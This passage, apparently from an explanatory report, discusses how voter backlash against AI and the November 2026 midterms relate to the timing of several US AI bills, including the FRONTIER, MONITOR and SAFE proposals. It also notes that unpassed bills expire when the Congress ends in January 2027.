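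Politicians came to fear those voters more. Cooper and colleagues noted in June that members of both parties had strong electoral reasons to act on AI before the midterms. The backlash against AI then helped define the election on 3 November. The SAFE outline came out 16 days later and the MONITOR Act two weeks after that, so the election result may have encouraged their sponsors. It can't have prompted the FRONTIER Act, the kill switch bill or either of Warner's bills, which all came before the election.

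The election also leaves this Congress very little time to act. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that hasn't passed by then will expire, as the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act did two years earlier. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second committee due to consider it. Beyer and his colleagues are still asking for comments on their bill. Sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce their bills in January, and can change any provision before they do.
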